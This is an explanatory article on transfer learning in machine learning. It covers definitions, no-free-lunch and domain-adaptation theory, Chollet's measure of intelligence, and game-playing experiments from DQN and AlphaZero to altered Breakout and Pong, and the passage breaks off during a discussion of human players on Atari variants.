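# Transfer across domains in machine learning: from single-game programs to general-purpose models

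## What transfer is, and three senses in which a system can be general

In machine learning, transfer is a change in performance in one domain that comes from learning in another. A domain is a family of tasks that share rules, inputs and skills, such as chess, Python programming or school mathematics. For a long time, artificial intelligence succeeded without transfer. A program could play chess or an Atari game better than almost anyone but do nothing else, and its developers started from scratch for the next game. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots answer questions, write code and pick up unfamiliar games with a single set of weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). Some of that breadth may come from transfer, but a good deal of it presumably comes from coverage, which means training directly on so many domains that none of them needs to help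 any other.

How much of a model's ability comes from direct training and how much from transfer affects how well developers can predict and control what it can do. If a model is good only at what they trained it on, they can roughly predict its abilities from the training data, and can prevent an unwanted ability by leaving out the data for it. If learning in one domain improves performance in others, the model may have abilities that nobody planned for.

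The concept of transfer probably comes from educational psychology. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the psychologist C. H. Judd, who held that people carry over what they have generalised from experience, so transfer requires some connection between the two activities. A violinist learns the piano faster than other beginners (positive transfer). Learning to ride a bicycle has no effect on piano playing (zero transfer). A Spanish speaker may use the wrong word or conjugation in French because the languages are so similar (negative transfer).

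### A chess program and a game of checkers

Suppose someone gives a strong chess program a checkers position. Both games use a board of 64 squares and require looking ahead, but they have little else in common. Checkers pieces move diagonally and capture by jumping, there is no checkmate, and under the usual rules a player who can capture must do so.

A chess program of the older kind is no help in checkers, because its programmers wrote down what to look for in a chess position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists king safety, pawn structure and bishop pairs among the features that the chess program Stockfish weighs, and none of these applies to checkers. The outcome is harder to predict for a neural network trained on chess, because it forms its own features in training and some of them, perhaps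 one that tracks which side is a piece ahead, might be useful in checkers. Transfer is positive if the chess network learns checkers better than a fresh network would, zero if the chess training makes no difference, and negative if it does harm. The compulsory capture in checkers is a likely source of harm, because a network that has learned from chess that the opponent can ignore an offered piece will misjudge many checkers positions.

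Researchers commonly measure "better" in three ways: how well the network plays before it has trained on any checkers, how many games it needs to reach a given standard, and how well it plays in the end. These measures can give different results. A chess network might start out no better at checkers than an untrained one, reach a decent standard in half as many games, and finish at the same level. Testing it only at the start or the end would show no transfer. Each measure also requires a comparison with the same network started from random weights and given the same supply of checkers games, because a good result alone shows only that the network can learn checkers.

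Zhuang and colleagues also give a formal definition. A domain is a pair $\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$, the space of possible inputs and the probability distribution over them. A task is a pair $\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f\}$, the set of possible answers and the function $f$ from inputs to answers, which the learner has to estimate from data. For chess, $\mathcal{X}$ contains the positions, $P(X)$ describes how often each arises, $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the moves and $f$ picks one. Transfer learning uses knowledge from one or more source domains and tasks to improve the estimate of $f$ in a target domain. Domains in this sense are narrower than in ordinary usage. Beginners' games and grandmasters' games follow the same rules but are two domains, because different positions arise in them. According to *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023), the field has no standard definition of transfer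 learning, and some authors use the term only for moving parameters from one model to another. These definitions all describe a technique that someone applies deliberately, but transfer can also be an unintended effect. A developer might add computer code to a language model's training text to make it write code, and find that its arithmetic has changed too.

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty approaches to overcoming negative transfer. One cause, described in *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021), is that even related tasks may make contradictory demands, so that improvement on one hinders the other. Learning a new task can also harm performance on an earlier one. If the developer trains the chess network on checkers, it may forget its chess. This is called catastrophic interference, and AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for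 more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of a Stanford study panel's 2021 report, describes the problem as pervasive.

A developer who wants the chess program to play checkers has several ways to go about it, and they supply most of the remaining vocabulary. Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training. For a language model it usually means predicting the next piece of text, and the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything; for a chess network it might mean predicting the next move in millions of old games. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of data, here perhaps some thousands of checkers games. In reinforcement learning (RL) the network plays checkers by trial and error and receives a reward for winning, without ever seeing the correct move. (Transfer came late to this branch of the field: Taylor and Stone (2009),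 in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, wrote that researchers had only recently begun to apply the idea there.)

In in-context learning, the user puts the rules and a few sample games into the model's input, and the model then plays without any change to its weights. This works only for models that take text or some equally flexible format, since a chess network's input has no place for a page of rules. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave their language model GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, whereas fine-tuning usually takes thousands. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. To reduce this uncertainty, researchers test models on held-out tasks, which they exclude from training. Checkers is a held-out task for a network trained only on chess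 games, but almost certainly not for a model trained on much of the web, where many pages explain the game.

### Three things that people call general

Sometimes "general" describes a method. Silver and colleagues used one learning algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate instance from random weights for each game. The same algorithm could presumably have produced a strong checkers player, but the chess instance would have contributed nothing to it. The AI100 panel said the methodology behind the Go program AlphaGo was general, "but the Go player was not". A general method is easily confused with a general player. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called DeepMind's Atari player "a general purpose learning agent" because the same architecture and settings worked across 49 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015),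 which describes an improved version, states the aim more exactly: a single algorithm that learns to play each game separately.

"General" can also describe a trained model that does many tasks with one set of weights. Gato, the model presented in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. But its developers trained it on 604 tasks, and for the simulated control tasks they used recordings of specialist agents that could already do each task. Such a model can be expected to play checkers only if checkers was among its training tasks.

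In the most demanding sense, a general system can learn tasks it never trained on from instructions, a few examples or a little practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, similarly defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation handles new cases of a known task, such as a chess position absent from training. Broad generalisation handles unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks, and extreme generalisation handles new tasks that share only abstract features with the old ones. For a chess player, checkers probably falls somewhere in the middle. Chollet also considers what the developers knew. If they expected checkers and designed the network's input to fit any game on an 8-by-8 board, they did some of the generalising themselves.

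A narrow system performs one task or a small set of closely related tasks. A general-purpose model performs tasks in many domains and can take on new tasks from instructions or examples. This definition doesn't specify how much the new tasks can differ from the training data, and much of the disagreement about these models is about that difference.

The systems appeared over about thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a search function and an evaluation function, an architecture that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces to the earliest days of computer chess. In 2013 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on seven Atari games from the screen image and the score, and by 2015 the method covered 49. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020, though as late as September 2021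 the AI100 panel classed all state-of-the-art applications as narrow AI. Gato came in 2022. From 2024 developers used large amounts of reinforcement learning to turn language models into reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The leading models of late 2026 build on that method and also operate software and play games that are new to them.

### Why breadth alone does not prove transfer

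When a person plays good chess, speaks French and repairs engines, other people infer an ability to learn. They are right to, since nobody is born with those skills. Chollet argues that the inference fails for machines, because developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Buying a hundred skills costs more than buying one, but it is the same kind of purchase. He objects on similar grounds to test batteries whose tasks the developers know beforehand, since they can prepare for each. (He grants that skill is the right measure where the task itself is the end goal. Someone who just wants a checkers opponent has no reason to care where its skill came from.)

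In a hypothetical experiment to measure transfer, developers train model A on chess, model B on mathematics and model C on both, then test each on new problems from both domains. An untrained network scores 5% on either test by guessing.

| Model | Training | Chess score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | chess only | 70% | 5% |
| B | mathematics only | 12% | 60% |
| C | chess and mathematics | 70% | 60% |

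C looks like the most general of the three, but its scores show only coverage, with no sign of transfer. They match A's score in chess and B's in mathematics, so a switch that sent chess problems to A and mathematics problems to B would do just as well. A's chess score and B's mathematics score are not evidence of transfer either, because they reflect ordinary learning within one domain.

Transfer can be measured by testing a model on a domain outside its training. B was not trained on chess but scores 12% on it, where guessing gives 5%, so training on mathematics raised its chess score by 7 points. A scores 5% on mathematics, which shows no transfer from chess, at least before A has any mathematics to learn from. C's scores show transfer only when compared with those of A and B. If C had scored 66% on mathematics, the 6 points above B's score would be a gain from chess, and a score of 52%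 would mean that chess had lowered the result by 8 points. Mathematics helps B at chess but adds nothing to C's chess score, perhaps because C learned everything useful from the chess data directly. Transfer should therefore be easiest to detect where data from the target domain are scarce, which is also where Zhang and colleagues consider transfer learning particularly useful.

The subtraction is only as reliable as the match between the models. C needs as much chess as A and as much mathematics as B. If the developers hold the total fixed and give C half of each, a lower score may reflect the missing data. If they give C the full amount of both, it trains for longer than B, and part of any gain may come from the extra training, regardless of subject. B's data must also be free of chess, because a mathematics corpus with a chapter of chess puzzles could produce the same 12% through coverage.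 This is hard to guarantee for models that learn from web text. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3's training text for test items and judged that the overlap had minimal effect on most datasets. For a few datasets where it could have inflated the scores, they withheld the results or marked them with an asterisk.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The developer of one of the largest models would have to train the whole model again with one domain left out to fill in such a table, at enormous expense. Most evidence on real systems is less direct.

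Theory can give conditions under which learning in one domain may or may not help in another, but its assumptions rarely fit a language model closely enough to give a numerical estimate. Training experiments come closest to the table, whether the domains are games, bodies of text or sets of reinforcement learning problems. With proper controls, they can show that training in one domain caused a change in another, but only for the models and amounts of data tested. Larger models may behave differently.

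Tests on unfamiliar games give evidence about whether a model can learn new tasks. If a model learns a game invented after its training ended, its success doesn't show which part of the training made that possible, and may be partly due to the harness (the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions). Correlations between test scores show whether models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. They cannot by themselves separate transfer from coverage, because if a developer gives each new model more data in every domain, all its scores rise together even when no domain helps another.

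Forecasts and expert surveys record what informed people expect to happen when skills improve together, but they are not observations of transfer. Experiments on confining what a model learns test for transfer in reverse, with developers removing a domain from training and checking whether the ability disappears. If it survives, either the ability came from other domains or the developers missed some of the data. Developers' reports of unplanned abilities are useful because they come from the largest models, where controlled experiments are rarest, but an ability that surprises a developer may still have been in the training data. Rules on general-purpose models show what lawmakers assume about breadth, which may be wrong.

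## What theory says about when learning in one domain helps in another

A network trained on a million chess positions will make good predictions about a new position only if it resembles the old ones in some way the network has learned. Transfer likewise depends on a resemblance between domains. Theorists have tried to work out how much two domains need to have in common, and their best-known result seems at first to rule out broad learners.

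### No free lunch

Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. This was the first no-free-lunch theorem for learning, and he and Macready published a version for search problems in 1997.

Suppose a learner sees the first three of five bits, 1 1 1, and has to guess the last two. There are four possible endings. A "repeater" assumes that patterns continue and guesses 1 1, while a "contrarian" assumes that they break and guesses 0 0.

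| Actual ending | Repeater's correct bits | Contrarian's correct bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 | 0 | 2 |

If all four endings are equally likely, both learners get half the unseen bits right on average, and so does anyone who guesses 1 0 or tosses a coin. Ordinary learning and transfer are both impossible under this assumption, because neither the bits already seen in a row nor a thousand earlier rows contain any information about the unseen bits.

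The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that this assumption undermines the common argument that, because of the theorem, no general-purpose algorithm can exist and researchers should concentrate on specific domains. For search problems, Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a problem's values among its inputs always produces a problem that is also in the set. A set that included chess would have to include games in which the strength of a position had nothing to do with where the pieces stood. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people work on are unlikely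 to form such a set.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a positive case for broad learners. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a long row of ones has low complexity and a typical row of coin tosses has close to the maximum. Fewer than one bit string in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. The average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, whereas real datasets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks as images and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks did provably better than chance, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than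 to complex ones, even before training, when their weights were random.

Wolpert doesn't dispute that real problems are unlike random ones. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that the theorems don't advocate a uniform distribution over problems, and that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. He objects that showing the real distribution is non-uniform doesn't establish which algorithm suits it. He gives the example of a scientist who tests several methods on held-out data and then adopts the worst. Without some assumption about the world, there is no formal reason to prefer the usual practice of adopting the best. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) asks in turn for a reason to postulate any distribution over problems, including Wolpert's uniform one.

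For transfer, I think the practical upshot is fairly modest.

The theorems allow for broad learners in a world with shared structure, but shared structure does not guarantee transfer. The image networks learned each table from that table's own data, so the experiment is evidence that the method is general in the same sense as AlphaZero's algorithm. It does not show whether a network that has learned about airline delays will learn about advertising clicks any faster.

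### A ceiling on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers. It has trained on a source domain $S$ and now has to work in a target domain $T$. They prove an upper limit on its error there:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of cases that the classifier $h$ gets wrong in the source and target domains. Any two classifiers of the permitted kind disagree with each other on some share of cases in the source and some share in the target. The divergence $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest gap between those two shares that any pair produces. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single permitted classifier achieves. The full theorem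 has another term, for estimating $d$ from limited samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from existing users' mail and now has to serve a new user. Suppose the filter is wrong on 5% of the old mail, half the divergence is 0.10, and the best joint filter is wrong on 1% of the mail in each domain, so that $\lambda$ is 0.02. The limit is then 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17. The reasoning takes three steps:

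- The two filters can disagree on at most 6% of the old mail, since whenever they disagree one of them is wrong.
- They can disagree on at most 16% of the new user's mail, because the gap is at most 10 points.
- The best joint filter is wrong on 1% of the new mail, so the original filter is wrong on at most 17%.

Now suppose the new user writes only in Finnish and none of the old users did. A flexible enough set of filters will include two that agree on all the old mail and disagree on all the Finnish mail. Half the divergence is then 1, the highest possible value, and the limit becomes 0.05 + 1.00 + 0.02 = 1.07. No filter can be wrong more than 100% of the time, so the developer learns nothing from this limit. The filter may still work reasonably well, perhaps because Finnish spam contains the same suspicious links.

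Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of five types of product, where the task was to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They estimated how far apart two product types were by training a simple classifier to distinguish their reviews. With clothing as the target, more distant sources led to higher error, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The theory was therefore useful for ranking sources but much less useful for predicting error rates.

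Showing transfer requires a comparison with a classifier trained only on the target, so a low limit on error is not enough. Another result in the same paper comes closer to that comparison. According to the bound, a learner that can mix source and target examples should ignore the source once it has more than about $C/A^2$ target examples, even if the source offers unlimited data. Here $C$ measures the complexity of the permitted classifiers and $A$ is the total divergence. With values close to those for the reviews ($C$ = 1,601 and $A$ = 0.715), the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. This fits the expectation that transfer matters most where target data are scarce.

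### Many tasks that share a part

The bound assumes that one classifier has to serve both domains. No single rule for choosing moves would do well at both chess and checkers, because they call for different moves, but programs for the two games might still share features such as a count of pieces. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) deals with this case. In it, a learner faces a stream of related tasks and uses some of them to find features that will suit the rest. In handwriting recognition, for example, straightening tilted characters helps with every letter, so a learner that discovers this step on some letters can reuse it on the others.

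Baxter shows that the number of examples needed for each task grows no faster than

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

up to a constant factor. Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ reflects how hard the features are to find. The learner pays $b$ once, and the tasks split the bill. With made-up values of 100 for $a$ and 10,000 for $b$, and ignoring the constant, the costs are as follows.

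| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 110,000 |

Learning 100 tasks separately would take 1,010,000 examples, about fifty times as many as learning them together. After enough tasks, the learned features are also likely to suit new tasks of the same family. Baxter describes an experiment in which he and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 other characters. A learner trained on only one task will probably pick up features specific to that task, which may be one reason to expect little transfer from a network trained only on chess.

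Baxter's result complicates the distinction between coverage and transfer. Training on many tasks is coverage, but if the tasks share a part, it also reduces the number of examples needed to learn the next task, which is transfer. The result requires the new task to come from the same family as the old ones (Baxter calls it an environment). That is easy to accept for Japanese characters. It is much less clear whether Python programming and chess belong to one family, and the theorem doesn't help decide this because it assumes the family is given.

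### Why nobody can calculate the transfer from text to chess

A developer cannot readily use the Ben-David bound to predict how much training on text will help a language model play chess. The bound covers only yes-or-no classification, while a language model chooses among thousands of possible next words. Even for a simplified task, such as judging whether a text is favourable and whether a chess position is winning, the divergence depends on how the learner represents its inputs. As raw input, an essay and a list of piece positions have almost nothing in common, and a large network can easily treat them in unrelated ways, so the bound is as uninformative as it was for the Finnish mail.

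Essays and chess games might lie closer together inside a trained network, because some of the features that track an argument through an essay may also track a threat through a sequence of moves. But those features exist only after training, when the developer can test the model on chess directly.

The exact divergence is also intractable to compute, even for simple linear classifiers. The estimate that Ben-David and colleagues used for the reviews is a lower bound, but their theorem requires an upper bound. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled examples from the target, and they point out that a developer with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. Researchers who want numbers for large models therefore run experiments and fit curves, known as scaling laws for transfer, to the results.

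### Chollet's measure, and what language models do with a new task

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. The more prior knowledge and experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill, the less intelligent it is, after allowing for how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two programs reach the same standard in checkers, one after 200 games and the other after two million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, unless its programmers built in most of what it needed to know about checkers.

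Chollet's example of skill gained from data is a program that stores situations with the right action for each and looks up the nearest match when it meets a new one. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game, but however much data it stored, it would generalise no further than its rule for finding the nearest match allows. Chollet also concludes from the no-free-lunch theorem that a learner has to make assumptions about its data, so people's ability to generalise comes from their inborn assumptions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

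In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet applies this view to language models. He argues that a model stores millions of small text-processing routines during training, and that a prompt with examples retrieves one of them rather than teaching the model a new skill. On this account, whether a model can solve a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, and hardly at all on how difficult it is. For some months after its release, for example, ChatGPT would answer that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo.

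The example supports his account of that model, but it's old. Developers have since corrected many such failures, though according to Chollet they did so case by case, without fixing the cause. He also writes that a model is helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. The leading models' 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, make such a strong claim hard to maintain.

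Those who see in-context learning as real acquisition also have a reply in principle. Suppose a user invents a code in which "river" means "left" and "candle" means "right", gives a few examples, and asks the model to follow directions written in the code. The model can't have stored these pairings, so it must have got them from the prompt. Chollet could answer that it had stored a routine for applying whatever substitutions a prompt contains. But a stored routine for taking in and following new rules is already a way of learning, if a limited one, and people presumably rely on something similar when they learn a card game from a rule sheet. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can combine such routines into a procedure it has never used, and how many examples it needs to do so, which Chollet's own measure is well suited to test.

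### Is any intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to drop the word "general". Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has long criticized the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. They propose aiming instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling such a system general and to using human performance as the standard.

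Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on no free lunch. A system with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. This is correct in the limit and consistent with Baxter's formula, in which the number of examples needed per task never falls below $a$. For a finite number of related tasks, though, the argument leaves out the examples saved by sharing what is learned. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, and add that negative transfer occurs when tasks compete for a network's capacity. They cite the protein-structure program AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one domain can achieve. They doubt that a system trained both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either task, unless it developed specialised parts internally.

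Their proposal still depends on transfer. They want systems to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and to build world models (internal models that predict how a situation will develop), because a system that starts with these should learn each new speciality faster.

LeCun had put the argument more bluntly in December 2025, when he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun thinks people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they don't notice the problems they can't handle. His example was chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

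Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. By "general" he meant that the architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought this was approximately true of both human brains and AI foundation models. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains could in principle learn anything computable, with finite time and memory they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

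Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. Hassabis describes what an architecture could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun describes what a system can do with limited ones, so their claims can both be true. Neither claim establishes how much transfer to expect. An architecture that can learn anything computable might still need to learn each domain from scratch, while a system that can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems might transfer very well among them. Chollet's position seems the most useful here because he treats generality as a matter of degree within a stated range of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but does not make the human body suited to the surface of Venus.

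The two men were closer to agreement about the systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that January that neither saw the large language models of the day as a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. The Decoder separately reported a similar view from Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models. He said that he would probably have called today's models AGI (artificial general intelligence) seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience.

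## Experiments with game-playing programs trained on one game or many

Games are convenient for measuring transfer. The score shows how well a program plays, and a researcher can change one rule or one colour and leave the rest alone. Researchers also know exactly what a network has learned from if it starts from random weights and plays only Breakout, whereas nobody can be sure what a model trained on web text has seen. Most of these experiments date from 2013 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than today's general-purpose models.

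### How the Atari player learns

DeepMind named its Atari player DQN, for deep Q-network. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which the network receives the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action (4 to 18, depending on the game), the network outputs a number, Q, that estimates how much reward the program will collect from then on if it takes that action. During training, any gain in score counts as a reward of 1 and any loss as −1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scoring.

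Learning repeats four steps:

1. The program takes the action with the highest Q, or sometimes a random one, so that it also gathers experience of actions it currently rates badly.
2. It stores the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen in a memory that holds the last million such records.
3. It draws 32 records from the memory at random. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, and random draws (known as experience replay) keep the last few seconds of play from dominating what the network learns.
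4. For each record it computes a target for Q and adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate closer to it.

The target is

$$y = r + 0.99\, \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward in the record, $s'$ is the next screen and $a'$ stands for any action available there. $\hat{Q}$ comes from an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes only now and then, because otherwise every adjustment would also move the target. Say the network rates moving left at 5.0 in some Breakout position. In the stored record, moving left led to a broken brick and a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has a rating of 6.0. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 6.0 = 6.94, so the old rating was too low and training raises it. Repeated over millions of records, this carries information about a reward back to the screens that came well before it.

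The procedure uses no game-specific concepts, such as bricks or spaceships. The developers supplied the images, the score, the number of lives left and the number of actions, but not what the actions do. They chose the settings through an informal search on five games and kept them for the other 44. The network is small, and Plaat describes the 2013 version, which has three hidden layers, as simpler than most networks used for supervised learning.

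Mnih and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN) from scratch for each of 49 Atari games, using 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games, and the tester had practised each game for about two hours. Playing all 49 took 49 sets of weights and roughly five years of accumulated play, because no training carried over from one game to another.

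### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero also learns from its own play, but it looks ahead before it moves. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, $p$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. During training, a tree search runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have a high $p$, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has rarely tried. The program then chooses a move with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

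AlphaZero plays both sides. When the game ends, each position in it has a known result $z$ (−1, 0 or +1) and a record $\pi$ of how the search divided its visits among the moves. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term is 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up. If the search spent 70% of its visits on a move to which the network had given a probability of 10%, the sum pushes that probability up. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network learns to guess what the search would have found, and the next search starts from better guesses.

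Silver and colleagues ran this procedure three times:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the input image | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the output can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights. The chess network overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and didn't lose any of their 100 match games. It could not have played shogi, because its input and output layers were built for the board, pieces and possible moves of chess. A researcher could have replaced those layers and kept the middle of the network, as researchers do in transfer experiments on Atari games.

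AlphaZero needs a perfect copy of the rules for its search. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) instead learned to predict the consequences of moves, and it mastered Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. But DeepMind again trained it separately on each game.

General game playing is an older line of research whose competitions began in 2005. In these competitions, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal logical language and has a short time to prepare before the match. Such a program can play checkers as soon as it has the rules, which AlphaZero's chess instance cannot do. It typically uses the rules to simulate many games and prefers the moves that lead to good results. After the match it keeps little or nothing of what it learned, so playing a hundred games of chess would not make it better at checkers. General game players are therefore general in that they can take on new games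 from instructions, but they show hardly any transfer between games.

### Small changes to a familiar game

An easier test than switching games is to alter the game the network already knows. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They used A3C, in which several copies of the agent play at once and pool what they learn. The agent scored 302 points after 43 million frames. Gamrian and Goldberg then added background decorations that don't affect the ball, the paddle or the bricks.

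| Change to the picture | Same agent, no further training | Same agent, picture translated back |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that changes place | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

At best, fine-tuning on the altered game took as long as training from random weights. Sometimes it took longer, which is negative transfer, even though most people would call the two versions the same game. With the rectangle, fresh networks reliably passed 300 points, while networks that started with the Breakout weights struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

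The last column of the table suggests that the agent still had its skill with the paddle but could no longer recognise the situations in which to use it. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a separate image generator to repaint each altered screen as ordinary Breakout, and the old agent played from the repainted screens as well as it had before the alterations. They chose among versions of the generator by the score each produced, which inflates these results a little, but hardly enough to explain a rise from 0 to 300. They found the same brittleness in the driving game Road Fighter, where an agent trained on the first level scored 0 points on each of the later ones.

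Other changes barely alter the picture but require different play. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes a system that learns cause and effect, such as which contacts make the ball bounce and which bricks give points, and uses that knowledge to plan its moves. After training on a small version of Breakout, it averaged 36 points on the standard version and 41 when the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels. An A3C agent trained on the standard version averaged 11 with the raised paddle. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the system averaged 35 and the A3C agent 8. The system could reuse what it had learned because the ball and bricks behave the same way in every version.

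This comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers gave no A3C score for the unaltered game, so the size of its drop is unknown. They also trained A3C for only 200,000 frames, compared with DQN's 50 million. The planner depended on a clean list of the objects on the screen, although the A3C agent had similar information, added to its image input, for these scores. Still, the result fits a view LeCun and his co-authors share, that a model of how the world works transfers better than learned responses to particular situations.

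In a newer study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made the games easier. They reasoned that an agent might fail at a harder version of its game because of the added difficulty, whereas a player who has understood the game should cope with a simpler one. They edited the game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

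In Pong, for example, the agents had instead learned to rely on the position of the computer opponent's paddle, which is a good clue to where the ball is because the opponent moves up or down to follow it. When Blüml and colleagues removed this clue by making the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agents performed worse, even though the ball was as visible as before and no harder to hit. Maps of which parts of the screen affected the agent's choices would not have revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

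Across 15 games with one variation each, even IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the variations. About 130 people also each played one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. People did better on 13 of the 15 variations than on the originals. They did slightly worse on the Bank Heist variation and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed.

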